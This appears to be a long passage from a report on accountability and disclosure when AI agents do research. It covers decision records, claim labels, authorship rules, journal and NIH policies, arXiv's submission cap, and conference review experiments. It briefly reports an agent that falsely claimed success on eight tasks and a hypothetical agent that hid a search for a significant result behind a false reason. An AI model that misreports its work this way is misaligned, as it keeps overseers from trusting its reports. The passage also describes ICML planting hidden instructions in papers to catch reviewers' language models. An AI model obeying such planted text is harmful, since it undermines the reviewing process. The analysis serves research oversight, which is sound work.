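Software can log every command automatically, but a person has to write the decision record, selecting the decisions that could have changed the result and giving the reasons for them. Some of those reasons never passed through the software. If the pharmacologist rejected a suggestion after talking to a colleague, the log contains her refusal but not the conversation. But nobody can rerun a study from a page of decisions. The statistician would use the decision record to find the choice he doubts, and the log to check whether things happened as she described.

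Her record for the drug study might contain these three entries:

| Stage | Agent's suggestion | Her decision | Her reason | Had she or the agent seen dizziness rates by age? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | Compare the drugs by the difference in risk or by the ratio | Chose the difference | Doctors need to know how many extra patients will feel dizzy | No |
| Plan | Count falls as dizziness, to get more cases among older patients | Rejected | Older people often fall for other reasons | No |
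| Data preparation | Drop the 8,600 patients with no blood-pressure reading | Changed: keep them and estimate the missing readings from their other records | Most are over 80, and the study is about age | No |

The third entry gives the statistician something to test. If he can get the data, he can repeat the analysis on the 11,400 patients who had readings and see whether the age difference disappears. Without the entry, he could have found the estimation step in the code, but he wouldn't have known that it replaced the agent's original approach. The last column matters just as much, because keeping the 8,600 patients is reasonable if she decided to before seeing the results, but suspicious if the age difference appeared only after she put them back. He can check her answers against the times in the trace.

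The researcher has to write these entries as she goes. Research Information's *As AI adoption grows, how should research record it?* notes that people use AI informally at many stages of a project and may not be able to reconstruct afterwards exactly how they used it. Once she knows the result, she can also easily remember a good reason for every step that led to it. *TRACE* would attach each decision, recorded in her own name and words, to the version of the work she examined.

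The record need not include every use of AI. The International Science Council (2026) proposes a reporting standard that separates minor assistance from contributions that replace a researcher's own decisions. Under that standard, the record would include the removal of 8,600 patients but not a corrected spelling mistake.

The test is harder to apply to choices that nobody noticed. If the agent miscalculated the patients' ages and the pharmacologist missed the error, her record will have no entry for it. *TRACE* tries to address this by also listing the consequential choices that the agent made without being asked, such as dropping a citation or changing the order of two hypotheses. That would help, but someone or something still has to recognize which of the agent's many small choices were consequential.

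### A status for each claim

Gusev and Bernal Neira propose changing what researchers publish as well as what they keep. Researchers would release each result as a short record containing the claim, its assumptions, how it has been checked, links to the proof or code, the search for earlier work, and what the result is for. They would write a fuller explanation when people needed one. Each claim would be labeled as machine-checked, reviewed by agents, audited by sampling, or reviewed by a person.

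The drug paper shows why a single label for a whole paper would not work. Its claims might have these statuses:

- *Among patients 65 and over, 9% of those on the new drug and 5% of those on the older one reported dizziness.* Machine-checked: a rerun of the code on the stored data gave the same figures.
- *The agent copied the patient counts from earlier trials correctly.* Audited by sampling: a person compared 59 random entries with the papers and found no errors.
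- *No earlier study has reported this age difference.* Reviewed by agents: a second agent repeated the search in two databases.
- *The new drug causes the extra dizziness.* Reviewed by a person, who assumed that doctors had not tended to give the new drug to frailer patients.
- *Older patients should start on a lower dose.* Nothing has checked this yet.

A doctor who read only "machine-checked" at the top of the paper might change a patient's dose based on the last claim. Separate labels would show her that the computer checked only the arithmetic.

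The labels identify the kind of check, not how well it was done. A careful agent may review a claim better than a hurried person. A claim can also be narrower than it looks, as with the OpenAI paper on Lech's conjecture, where the Lean code proved only a corollary. Gusev and Bernal Neira therefore want the record to include what the check covered, how it was done and what it found.

Their main argument for the system is that research has no accepted place for a result that a machine has checked and agents have reviewed, but no person has read. Its owner can either publish it as if a person had checked it, which would be dishonest, or hold it back until a person does, which may never happen. An honest label would let others use the result with appropriate caution or check it themselves.

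But splitting a paper into claims could hide how much they depend on one another. *TRACE* describes a team that discovers late in a project that an appendix table uses the wrong denominator for some variables. If the pharmacologist made that mistake in her dizziness rates, her conclusions about cause and dose would also be in doubt. Each claim's record should therefore link to the claims it relies on, so that if one is withdrawn, readers can see which others are affected. The record should also keep the claim's earlier status when that status changes. When an audit found the fault in the checker for Gusev and Bernal Neira's optimization bounds, the agents withdrew their earlier claim but kept the old records so that others could examine the change.

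### What records can't do

Some logs are too long to read. OpenAI's agents produced about 130 billion tokens, or roughly 100 billion words, while working on the Navier–Stokes equations. At 250 words a minute and 2,000 working hours a year, one person would need more than 3,000 years to read them. A long log can still be useful, because a program can search it and a person can go straight to the part that concerns one decision. The statistician, for example, only needs to see what the agent did with the missing blood-pressure readings.

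Exact reruns may become impossible when a company retires a model. Even before then, a model on a company's servers may give different answers to the same prompt. The agent's scripts in the drug study will still run without the agent, but a study that uses the model's judgments as data is harder to repeat. If the agent had read doctors' notes to decide which patients were dizzy, the pharmacologist would have to save its decision on each note. The statistician could then repeat every later step and ask a person to reclassify a sample of the notes. A researcher who needs exact reruns can use a model that she can download and store, though it may be less capable.

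Privacy limits what she can release, because a log of everything the agent read will contain patient records. She can publish the code with an invented data set in the same format, so that others can test the code but not the result. The hospital could also allow an outside auditor to rerun the analysis on its own computers. If she publishes a digital fingerprint of the data file, a short string of characters that changes whenever the file does, the auditor can confirm that the hospital has supplied the file used in the original analysis.

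Prompts can contain private details. *Disclosure is not documentation* proposes a structured record of the task, the model, how a person verified the output, and either the prompt or just its category. Recording only a category such as "data analysis" would protect patients' privacy, but it would also hide a leading question in the prompt.

If each entry takes five minutes, recording twelve important decisions takes an hour and recording 300 individual prompts takes 25 hours, which is longer than the agent's entire computing allowance in the drug study. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Back to Basics* (2026) argues that demanding and vague reporting rules push researchers to hide their use of AI. It makes sense to have software record the versions, files and commands, and to ask people only for the decisions and reasons that software can't capture.

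An agent's own account of its work may also be wrong. Ding and colleagues cite a test in which an agent claimed success on all eight tasks, but verification confirmed none of them. They also warn that a summary in a log can differ from what the agent ran. A separate program should therefore record the agent's actions as they happen, in a log the agent cannot edit.

An agent's reasons are harder to verify than its actions. Suppose the agent says it chose a definition of dizziness because most researchers use it. If the trace shows that it tried eleven others first and kept the only one that gave a significant result, the statistician has good reason to doubt the explanation. But a trace without this pattern doesn't prove that the explanation is true. He will learn more by running the analysis with the other definitions and checking whether the conclusion holds.

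The pharmacologist's account deserves some scepticism too. She may leave out a decision because it looks bad or because she didn't see that it mattered. An auditor could pick a few of the agent's choices at random from the log, decide which could have changed the result, and check whether her decision record includes them.

### Which records are already in use

Many programmers keep a history of the changes to their code, with a date and a short note for each. *Learning Scientific Exploration from Human Research Decision Trajectories* (2026) reports that the histories of projects behind AI conference papers contained abandoned ideas and experiments that the final papers had left out. The researchers then asked AI models to propose the next decision in other projects, and the models did better with lessons drawn from these histories than with lessons drawn from the finished papers alone. But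 a history contains only what someone saved, so an agent that overwrites a failed attempt before saving it may leave no record of it.

*Who did the thinking*, from the UC OSPO Network (a group of open-source offices at the University of California), reviewed 547 environmental science papers from 2024 to 2026 that used language models. The papers routinely named the model but almost never recorded which of its suggestions about methods the researchers had accepted, revised or rejected.

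The network has its own protocol for recording this, also called TRACE but separate from the proposal above. For each decision, researchers note who suggested it, whether they had asked for the suggestion, and what they did with it. Five projects at UC Berkeley use the protocol, so some researchers are willing to keep such records, but this doesn't show that the records help anyone find more errors.

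Simpler tools are available to anyone. The University of Göttingen's *AI tools for research* offers a log with one row for each task. The researcher records the tool she used, what she asked it to do, the material it processed and how a person checked the result. The Netherlands eScience Center (2026) has designed a machine-readable file format in which developers can mark the parts of a program that AI helped write, and can record security reviews and computing hours.

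Trattner's decision record and Ding and colleagues' checklist are still proposals, although many developers already release some of the items on the checklist. Gusev and Bernal Neira published their agents' reviews, proof checks and literature searches along with the papers, but their system of labels would need journals, preprint servers and funders to adopt it. Mathematics is closest to having something similar, in Tao's Palomar registry, but a registry of Lean proofs can't record the pharmacologist's claims about dizziness.

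## Who answers for the work, and what must be disclosed?

Suppose the statistician uses the pharmacologist's records to find a fault in the drug study. The agent used each patient's current age instead of their age at the first prescription, which put some patients in the wrong age group. The statistician writes to the journal. Someone has to reply, rerun the analysis with the right ages, and correct or retract the paper. If doctors have already changed doses because of the paper, someone may also have to explain the mistake to a hospital or a court.

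### Why an agent cannot be an author

Soon after ChatGPT came out in November 2022, several journals published papers that named it as a co-author. Most publishers now forbid this. *AI Disclosure Without Protection* (Li, 2026) reviewed the public policies of ten publishers, conferences and ethics bodies and found that none lets an AI tool be an author. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) has the same rule in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing*, a section it added in January 2026.

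Resnik, Hosseini and Pennock (2026) defend the rule in *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents* by separating causing harm from being to blame for it. A three-year-old who breaks a plate in a gift shop caused the damage, but we don't blame them for it. We may blame the parent, who had a duty to watch the child and could understand that duty. The agent that got the ages wrong likewise caused the error, but Resnik and colleagues argue that it doesn't understand moral duties as people do and has no motivation of its own to follow them. For the same reason, it can't consent to publication, which many journals require of every author.

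They admit that philosophers disagree about what moral agency requires, and that some already grant current AI systems a degree of it. The rule can hold despite that dispute, because an editor who wants a correction needs someone who has access to the patient records and something to lose. A change in the law might not settle the matter either. American corporations have had legal rights for over 130 years and still cannot be named as inventors on patents.

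In *Responsibility is not required for authorship*, Levy (2024) accepts that an AI system can't answer for a paper, but he doubts that most human authors can either. In a large medical study, one person may run the statistics while another recruits patients at one of many hospitals, and often nobody can vouch for the whole. ICMJE expects every author to be accountable for all aspects of the work, but Levy thinks many credited authors don't meet that standard.

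He sees three options. Journals could drop accountability as a requirement for authorship, which might allow AI systems to be authors. They could enforce it, which would exclude many people who now count as authors. Or they could ask each author to answer only for their own contribution. The last option fits current practice best and still excludes agents as authors. But in the drug study, the agent calculated the ages and no human author's contribution includes that step, so one of them has to take responsibility for it.

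An agent might do nearly everything, so that no person has contributed enough to be an author. Resnik and colleagues reply that people should then contribute more, preferably from the start. If it is too late for that, someone could still audit the data, propose another interpretation or reproduce the experiment. Pennock had already argued in *AI and Responsible Authorship* that authorship is less about writing the text than about authorizing a paper as a fair representation of the evidence. On that view, the pharmacologist can be the author of a paper an agent drafted, as long as she knows the evidence well enough to judge it.

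### What the human authors owe

Resnik and colleagues give scientists who use agents three duties. The first is to supervise the agent closely, as if it were a graduate student who will make some mistakes. The second is to disclose what the agent contributed. The third is to stay accountable after publication by answering questions, sharing data and code, correcting the record, and responding to allegations of misconduct. If the agent invents data or copies text, the scientist is morally responsible and may be legally liable.

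They concede this can look harsh, since a lead researcher does not usually take full responsibility for a student's misdeeds. But a university can hold the student responsible, which it can't do with an agent.

US federal rules allow a finding of misconduct against someone who acted recklessly, even without intending to deceive. Resnik and colleagues consider it reckless to use AI in research without reviewing its output. By that standard, the pharmacologist would have been reckless if she had published the agent's draft unread. Missing the wrong ages after running every reasonable check would have been an honest mistake. A researcher who skims forty papers and signs them all is harder to judge. Resnik and colleagues say that a misconduct charge over an agent's actions would be unprecedented, and that institutions need clearer guidance on how to distinguish negligence from recklessness.

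### Can anyone answer for work they could not check?

In *Benefits and Risks of Using AI Agents in Research*, an essay in the *Hastings Center Report*, Hosseini, Murad and Resnik describe a "responsibility gap". They compare researchers who rely too much on agents to drivers who crash while using a Tesla's driving assistance. Nobody can hold the machine accountable, but a person with too little training, or with a result too complicated for anyone to understand, is not fully responsible either.

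Hosseini and Resnik, who co-wrote the essay, returned to the problem eight months later in the paper with Pennock. They call it morally indefensible to leave no one responsible, and conclude that the people using the agent must be responsible. That is a good reason to appoint someone, but it doesn't show that this person could have prevented the error. Gusev and Bernal Neira say that a responsible person who can't check the claim provides "a signature rather than a safeguard".

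"Answering for" a paper can mean vouching that it is right, or promising to investigate any doubts and fix what is wrong. ICMJE's wording, as Levy reads it, may require only the promise. He thinks that is too weak, because an administrator who took no part in the research could make it. But the promise still has value when an agent did the work, because the pharmacologist can keep it only if she has saved the data, the code and the log, and can find someone who can understand them. When no person can examine a result, nobody can honestly make even the promise. The *Hastings* essay suggests that science might treat such results as provisional, as it does preprints.

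The pharmacologist's employer should share the responsibility. Her hospital may have chosen the agent, failed to train her to check its output, and promoted people for publishing more. The essay recommends that institutions train researchers to verify AI output, and that teams consider naming an "AI guarantor" who takes responsibility for the AI-assisted parts of a study. A guarantor would supply what is missing from Levy's third option. But if a hospital named one guarantor for forty teams, that person could be blamed for errors while adding very little checking.

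A simpler answer is for researchers to publish only what they can defend. This need not be very restrictive. Gusev and Bernal Neira allow three days to review each paper, so a researcher who spent one day a week checking could get through about sixteen papers a year. The limit would mainly affect people running agents on the scale of Gusev and Bernal Neira's experiment. Gusev and Bernal Neira object that holding back sound work wastes it, and would rather release it under their system of labels. Researchers could satisfy both positions by putting their names to the findings they can defend and releasing the rest as unread.

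### What publishers want to know

The JAMA Network, which publishes the *Journal of the American Medical Association*, and Elsevier both revised their AI rules in August 2026. NISO's *JAMA Network Releases Updated AI Guidance for Authors* (2026) quotes the JAMA Network as holding authors responsible for all content, whether AI or people produced it. RheumNow's *Updated Guidance for Artificial Intelligence Use in Medical Publications* (2026) summarizes the details, and its author discloses using AI to research and organize the summary. Elsevier's rules are in its *Generative AI policies for journals*.

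| Use of AI | JAMA Network | Elsevier |
|---|---|---|
| Spelling and grammar checks | Allowed, no disclosure | Allowed, no disclosure |
| Help with preparing the manuscript | Allowed, with disclosure in the acknowledgments | Allowed, with a separate declaration in the article |
| References | AI must not generate or format them | AI may suggest or organize them, if authors check and declare it |
| Charts of results | Allowed, with details in the figure legend | Allowed if they follow reproducibly from the data, with details in the methods section |
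| The research itself | Allowed, with a description in the methods section | Allowed, with a reproducible description in the methods section |

The JAMA Network also bars authors from using AI to draft opinion articles, letters to the editor and replies to reviewers. According to RheumNow, editors had seen more submissions with invented citations, and a surge of opinion pieces and letters from authors without expertise in the topic.

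A JAMA disclosure must give the software's name, version and manufacturer, the dates of use, and how and where the authors used it. The authors must also confirm that they take responsibility for the content. Elsevier's declaration for manuscript preparation must state the tool, the purpose and the extent of the authors' oversight, and its suggested wording is two sentences long. Zhang (2026) explains in *Updated generative AI policies for journals* that Elsevier separates preparing a manuscript from doing the research. The drug study would need a short declaration of the agent's help with the draft, and a description in the methods section of how the agent searched the literature and analyzed the patient records.

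The methods section matters far more to the statistician, who would learn little from a statement that the pharmacologist "used an AI agent for data analysis". Resnik and colleagues want authors to state exactly what the agent contributed, such as whether it designed an experiment or only carried one out. They also ask for the model's training data, which most researchers can't supply for a commercial model. For manuscript preparation, Elsevier takes a more practical approach and advises authors to keep logs, prompts, outputs and evidence of their own checking, which editors can ask to see. A decision record would provide similar evidence for the analysis.

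Rules differ more widely elsewhere. When Li checked in April 2026, Wiley wanted the disclosure in a cover letter that only editors see. The machine-learning conferences NeurIPS and ICLR required disclosure only when AI had played an important part. The AI ethics conference AIES 2025 had banned AI-generated text outright. An author who resubmits a rejected paper to another venue may therefore have to rewrite the disclosure, or may find that the paper's use of AI is not allowed there.

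### A common standard

A group working through the World Conferences on Research Integrity is drafting a shared standard. Weaver, Seghers and colleagues describe three rounds of consultation. In the first, from December 2025 to February 2026, the group asked what researchers needed. The second ran from July to October 2026. The third, planned for late 2026 and early 2027, is meant to refine a draft "Vancouver Standard".

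*Towards a Global Reporting Standard for AI Disclosure* (Weaver, McNeice and colleagues, 2026) contains the second-round proposal. The proposal covers all AI systems, not only language models, and every research task that might influence the results or how authors report them. For now it applies only to peer-reviewed articles, not to grant proposals, data sets or code.

Authors would disclose any use of AI that substantively shaped or replaced human judgment, even if a person later checked the result. To decide, they would ask whether another researcher in the field would reasonably need to know about that use to understand the study or judge its reliability. Several small uses could together require disclosure.

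Most of the design is still undecided. The group has proposed eighteen categories of task, from generating ideas to editing text, and asked whether they suit every field. It has not settled whether disclosures belong in the relevant sections of an article, in a separate statement or in both. A separate statement is easier to find and compare, but it takes the information out of context and may single out AI use as shameful.

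The group also asked whether authors who made no substantive use of AI should have to say so. At present, a missing statement could mean that the authors used no AI, thought their use too minor to mention, hid it, or never considered the question. JMIR (2023), a publisher of digital-health journals, took a step in this direction in October 2026, when it amended its policy so that authors answer a dedicated question about generative AI at submission. It publishes the disclosure.

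The part on verification may prove the most useful in the standard. A statement like "The authors reviewed all AI-generated content" would fit almost any paper. The draft also gives examples that name who checked what, and against which source. The pharmacologist could have written that she compared the ages of twenty patients with their first prescriptions. She would have had to make that comparison first, and it might well have caught the error. Some researchers think this much detail is too great a burden, and the group has not decided whether to require it.

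### Rules for grant applications

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the country's main public funder of medical research, is concerned with whether an applicant's ideas are their own, whereas journals are concerned with who will answer for a paper. NIH's *Apply Responsibly* (2025) announced that from September 25, 2025, the agency would not consider applications if AI had substantially developed them or sections of them. Applicants may still use AI in limited ways to reduce paperwork. At the same time, NIH limited how many applications each researcher can submit.

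The announcement does not define "substantially developed". Suppose the pharmacologist has her own idea for a study of dizziness and age, and an agent turns her notes into a full proposal. Suppose also that a colleague takes an idea from an agent but writes every word of his proposal himself. The rule seems more likely to apply to her proposal than to his, although his idea is less original.

The University of Rochester tells its researchers that NIH may refer a case for a possible finding of research misconduct if it detects AI use after an award. *NOT-OD-25-132 AI and Submission Limits Guidance for NIH Applications*, from the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), says a researcher could lose the grant for improper use, such as plagiarism or fabricated citations. UCSF also requires investigators to certify that AI did not substantially develop their applications. This certification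 puts responsibility on record, but places all of it on the investigator.

### How often authors disclose

Few authors report using AI. Awesome Capital's *How Often Researchers Disclose Use of AI in Their Papers* (2026) summarizes two studies of manuscripts submitted to the JAMA Network and to journals of the British publisher BMJ, in which between 3.3% and 5.7% of authors disclosed it. The JAMA study, by Perlis and colleagues, covered submissions since the network began requiring disclosure in 2023. The most commonly disclosed use in that study was correcting or refining language, at 68%. Some of this language editing would no longer need to be disclosed under the new rules, so the disclosure rate could fall even if authors became more honest.

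These rates don't show how many authors hid their AI use, because nobody knows how many had used AI in a way the journals asked them to disclose. If a quarter of the authors had, even the higher rate would mean that fewer than one in four of those users disclosed it.

Surveys suggest that at least some researchers deliberately leave their AI use undisclosed. Li cites a 2025 survey of 5,000 researchers in which 17% of mid-career respondents said they had used AI to write part of a paper without disclosing it, and 47% said they would be willing to. In a 2026 survey that Weaver, Seghers and colleagues cite, about a third of researchers said they had never disclosed AI use when publishing, though some of them may have used it only for minor tasks.

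Authors have a reason not to disclose that they used AI. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite thirteen experiments in which people who disclosed using AI were trusted less than people who said nothing. Lower trust does not necessarily lead to rejection, but in an experiment closer to peer review, cited by Li, disclosing AI help lowered a manuscript's average rating and made the ratings more varied, especially when AI had generated content and not just edited it. An author who discloses can therefore expect a lower score that depends more on who reviews the paper.

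Readers may be justified in trusting work less when its author discloses using an agent, because agents make mistakes and the disclosure is a reason to look for them. But it is unfair that an author who used the same agent and didn't disclose it avoids the extra doubt.

### Stricter enforcement or more protection?

Journals could try to make hiding more costly. Suppose that disclosure lowers a paper's chance of acceptance from 30% to 25%, which costs the author a twentieth of an accepted paper on average. If the journal catches one hidden use in a hundred, the punishment has to be as bad as losing five accepted papers before honesty pays:

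0.05 ÷ 0.01 = 5

If one in ten people is caught, a penalty equal to losing half a paper is enough. Catching more people would therefore allow much milder penalties, but it is hard. Gusev and Bernal Neira point out that rewording can defeat both watermarks and detectors of AI text, and that detectors wrongly flag the work of people writing in a second language more often than that of others. They conclude that journals can't enforce any rule that requires proof of human contribution, and shouldn't try. ICMJE's *Editors' Role in Ensuring Responsible Use of AI* advises editors to ask authors about their use of AI but to remember that some may not disclose it.

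Journals can enforce accuracy more easily than honesty about which tools authors used. An editor can confirm that a reference does not exist without knowing who invented it, and Elsevier warns that fabricated references may lead to rejection. Editors could also ask a random sample of authors for their records. This would expose authors who falsely claimed to have checked an analysis, but it would often miss those who denied using an agent at all.

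The alternative is to make disclosure less likely to hurt a paper's chance of acceptance. In the example above, if disclosure had no effect on that chance, authors would have nothing to gain by hiding their use of AI, and even a small risk of getting caught would be a reason to disclose it. Of the ten organizations in Li's review, only Wiley stated that AI use in preparing a manuscript is not grounds for rejection. It put the statement in its guidelines for authors, where reviewers may never see it. Li proposes that every organization include this rule in its instructions to reviewers and explain how to read a disclosure, distinguishing between different uses of AI. Authors who suspect that a disclosure counted against them should also have somewhere to complain.

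Nobody has shown that these protections work, and a reviewer who dislikes AI can find another reason to reject a paper. Li also wants reviewers not to treat disclosure as a signal about the quality of the research. That goes too far if it discourages them from using what they learn from the disclosure. A reviewer who reads that an agent calculated the patients' ages should check that step more carefully, and should lower the score only if she finds a problem with it.

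Journals could reasonably protect authors who disclose their use of AI while still punishing those who lie about their checking or invent references. This is harder under NIH's rule, because an applicant who admits that AI substantially developed her proposal gives NIH grounds to refuse it. Applicants who relied most on AI therefore have the strongest reason not to disclose it.

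## What controls apply before the results are published?

A disclosure statement arrives with the paper, so moderators and reviewers still have to read both. Preprint servers and conferences have therefore begun to control what reaches them. Most of the new rules protect moderators and reviewers from work that nobody has checked. A few controls instead hold back correct results because their release could do harm. The rules against unchecked work don't prevent that harm, since a limit on papers per author won't stop a single dangerous paper, and careful checking makes a dangerous method more useful to anyone who wants to misuse it.

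### arXiv's monthly cap

arXiv, the world's largest preprint server, lets researchers post papers without peer review. Volunteer moderators check only that each submission is a proper piece of research and belongs in its category. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, explains why they can't keep up. Monthly submissions rose from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024, and then to 40,363 in September 2026. The first doubling took eight years and the second took two. The latest month's papers also generated almost 9,000 support tickets, more than one for every five submissions.

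Since October 1, 2026, each submitter may send at most two new papers to arXiv per calendar month and have no more than three in progress at once. Moderators could already restrict people who sent far too many papers, but only case by case. Boboris calls the cap a stopgap while arXiv improves its tools and works out what to expect from authors who use AI. Thomas Dietterich, chair of arXiv's editorial advisory council, said that a fairly small share of authors send many low-quality papers, which can delay other people's work by days or weeks (quoted in Gault, 2026). arXiv also complains of "thin papers of narrow scope" and of authors who split one study into several articles.

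The cap applies only to the person who submits the paper. The blogger telescoper (2026), who writes about astronomy and open-access publishing, expects large collaborations to get around it by taking turns submitting. According to Avasthi (2026), a critic of the cap, rejected papers count toward the limit, but papers withdrawn before arXiv announces them do not. Under the cap, one submitter would need eleven months to post Gusev and Bernal Neira's 22 complete drafts, or five and a half months if the two men shared the job.

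arXiv received 42,152 submissions in October, the first month under the cap, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That was another record, and 4.4% more than in September. The cap is meant to share out the moderators' time more fairly, so the waiting time for an ordinary author would be a better test of it than the number of submissions. The increase doesn't show that the cap failed, because nobody knows how many papers would have arrived without it, and it was never a limit on the total. If 30,000 people submit papers in a month, the cap allows 60,000.

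arXiv had tried other measures first. In late 2025 it stopped taking review articles and position papers in computer science unless they had passed peer review. In January 2026 it began requiring new authors to get an endorsement from an established one, and in May it announced one-year bans for people who submit careless AI-generated work. A critic quoted in Inside Higher Ed's *Ban on Authors Who Submit AI Content “Welcome but Unenforceable”* (2026) doubted that arXiv's staff could find enough of the offending papers. A ban requires someone to read a paper and judge it, whereas a computer can enforce a cap by counting. That makes the cap cheap, but it treats a careful author with three good papers like a careless one with three bad ones.

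### STOC's author videos

The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, is less concerned about nonsensical papers than about correct ones whose authors don't understand them. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* says that AI now lets people make progress on important open problems without knowing the field or why the problem matters. Such authors might speak at the conference and be unable to answer basic questions.

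The 2025 and 2026 conferences each received about 800 submissions. For 2027 the committee expected 1,200 to 1,600, and its public list shows 1,665. The committee has 99 members. If three of them read each paper, each member would read about 50, up from 24, though outside reviewers will read some of the papers.

STOC adopted five rules for 2027, which it describes as experiments:

- No one may be an author of more than five submissions.
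- Submissions carry their authors' names, and all authors must be human.
- The organizers post every submission publicly.
- Each paper comes with a video in which an author explains it.
- Authors and reviewers may all use language models, and must say how they did.

Public posting is meant to discourage half-finished drafts. It also makes it easier for reviewers to use AI, since pasting a confidential paper into a commercial model could breach the author's trust. When STOC offered authors optional AI feedback for the 2026 conference, it had to promise that the system would not store their papers or train on them. Such promises hardly matter when a paper is public. STOC's *Call for Papers* originally told authors to post their submissions on arXiv themselves. An author with five papers of her own would have run into arXiv's cap, but under the later rules the organizers post the papers.

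STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allows authors to use AI to prepare the slides for their 20- to 30-minute videos, but requires one of them to appear on screen and give the talk. Authors can't use the video to supply a proof that is missing from the paper. Reviewers don't have to watch the videos, and 1,665 of them at 25 minutes each would last almost 700 hours. But reviewers may reject a paper because of a poor talk without considering the paper's technical merits.

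That last rule could make the conference lose some good theorems, because a speaker who is nervous or working in a second language may understand a proof but explain it badly. The rule is easier to defend for a conference, where authors have to present their work, than for a journal. A recorded talk is also a fairly weak test of understanding, since an author can rehearse a script that an agent wrote, whereas questions are harder to prepare for. The machine-learning journal TMLR has tried asking authors what a symbol in their paper means, or which part of the text supports a claim in the abstract. *AI代写论文露馅* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports that some could not answer.

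STOC will announce its decisions on February 1, 2027, so there is no evidence yet that the videos help. Submissions doubled despite the five-paper limit, although they might have increased more without it.

### Requiring people to write the paper

The position-paper track at NeurIPS, which publishes arguments rather than experiments, took a stricter approach in 2026. Authors could use AI in their research, but people had to write the paper, with AI limited to copy-editing and similar small changes. The track's chairs explain in NeurIPS (2026) that a careful author might verify every line an AI system writes, but readers can't know whether she did. Reviewers then have to verify the text themselves.

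To enforce the rule, the chairs used Pangram, a commercial program that detects AI-generated text. It divides a paper into passages, estimates the probability that AI wrote each one, and flags those above 0.75. The paper's score is the share of passages flagged. With the usual passage length of 250 to 350 words, 28.2% of the 2026 submissions scored 100%, compared with 8.2% the year before.

A few AI-written sentences might be enough to get a long passage flagged, so the chairs switched to passages of about 100 words. This made the test more lenient. Of ten papers that ChatGPT had written for the purpose, all had scored 100% with long passages. With the shorter ones, none scored 100% and only seven reached 90%. The chairs then combined the scores with other evidence:

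| Share of passages flagged | Other evidence | Outcome | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% or more | None needed | Rejected without review | 77 |
| 80% or more | An author had sent several solo papers, at least one of them above this score, or had another paper rejected under the rule | Rejected without review | 79 |
| 50% or more | The authors had denied using AI or declared nothing | Rejected without review | 22 |
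| 80% to 90% | None | Authors asked for evidence | 123 |

The 178 rejected papers were 18.4% of all submissions, and their authors normally could not appeal. The other 123 had until June 15 to produce a version history. It had to include the paper before any AI use, the paper just after the heaviest AI editing, and the final text, along with an analysis showing that the AI had added no ideas. The chairs expect such records to become standard. An honest author whose software keeps no old versions would have had trouble complying.

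Some of the rejected authors may have followed the rule. The chairs cite audits in which Pangram wrongly flagged fewer than one in a thousand human-written texts, which would mean about one wrongly flagged paper in this track. Papers that a person wrote and AI polished are harder to judge. To test such cases, the chairs took passages from ten papers published in 2022, before ChatGPT, and had a model edit them in various ways. Pangram flagged none of the permitted edits.

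Ten passages are very few. Even if the program flagged 26% of passages edited in a given way, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing no flags among ten:

(1 − 0.26)¹⁰ ≈ 0.05

A paper was at risk only if the program flagged most of its passages. This protects authors who used AI here and there, but not those who polish every paragraph in a way that the program flags. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) cites a test of five detectors on 50,156 reviews, in which the detectors frequently mistook polished human writing for AI writing.

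The rule reduced the reviewers' work, but it's unclear whether it kept out bad papers, because nobody reviewed the ones it rejected. The chairs could find out by sending a random sample of the rejected papers to reviewers who don't know the scores.

### AI-written papers that passed

Reviewers do accept papers that AI has written. The NeurIPS chairs ran Pangram, a detector of AI-generated text, on papers from FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing. About two of the 204 papers accepted in 2025 scored at least 90%, compared with none of the 159 from 2022. The chairs also mention an earlier analysis that classed 1% of the papers accepted at ICLR 2026 as AI-generated. These figures describe only the writing, so they don't show whether a person or an agent did the research.

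*The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025) describes how Sakana AI's agent produced papers from idea to manuscript. In 2025, with the organizers' consent, the researchers submitted three of them to a workshop at ICLR. One received an average score of 6.33, enough for acceptance, even though the reviewers knew that some submissions might come from an AI system. The researchers withdrew it before publication, as agreed. The result is less impressive than it may seem, because people had picked the three papers from a larger batch and workshops accept a much larger share of submissions than the main conference does.

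### Does it matter whether reviewers use AI?

Conferences also have to decide how reviewers may use language models. Kim and colleagues tested two policies at ICML 2026, which received 24,661 submissions, almost four times as many as in 2023. The conservative policy banned any use of language models in reviewing. The permissive policy let reviewers use them to understand a paper and its related work, and to polish their own writing, but not to judge the paper or draft the review. Authors could require the conservative policy, and did so for 29.4% of papers. For a subset of papers and reviewers, the conference assigned the policy at random.

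The choice of policy made almost no difference to acceptance rates or scores. The conference accepted 27.0% of papers under one policy and 26.5% under the other, and average scores differed by 0.01. Reviews under the permissive policy were 5.5% to 7% longer. Area chairs, who oversee reviewers, rated these reviews slightly better, by 0.08 on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5.

This was a comparison of policies, and many reviewers ignored theirs. In an anonymous survey with 1,486 responses, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban admitted using a language model, while 36.5% of those under the permissive policy admitted at least one forbidden use. Altogether, 91.5% of reviewers under the permissive policy used one. If these figures hold for everyone, the two groups differed in use by

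91.5% − 22.5% = 69 percentage points

so the experiment would show roughly two thirds of any effect that using a model had on scores. Scaling up a difference of 0.01 accordingly still gives a tiny number. The real gap in use may have been smaller, though. Pangram classed only 52.2% of reviews under the ban as human-written, against 37.0% under the permissive policy. Either many reviewers hid their use of AI or the program misjudged their writing, and the survey can't tell which.

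ICML caught some offenders by hiding instructions in papers for any language model that read them. This identified several hundred reviews that had broken the rules, and ICML then rejected papers that these reviewers had submitted themselves. Reviewers who broke the rules often blamed their workload or said they weren't sure what was allowed. Harsher penalties might deter some of them but wouldn't reduce their workload.

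The ICML experiment measured decisions, confidence, length and perceived quality, but not how many errors the reviewers found, which matters most for agent-written papers. In an earlier experiment that Kim and colleagues cite, only one of 79 human reviews mentioned a flaw that researchers had inserted, while GPT-4 could find some of the flaws. A conference could repeat the ICML experiment with planted errors. Until one does, there is little reason to expect a ban on AI to improve reviewing, and the reviewers who used AI reported saving time.

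### Venues for agents

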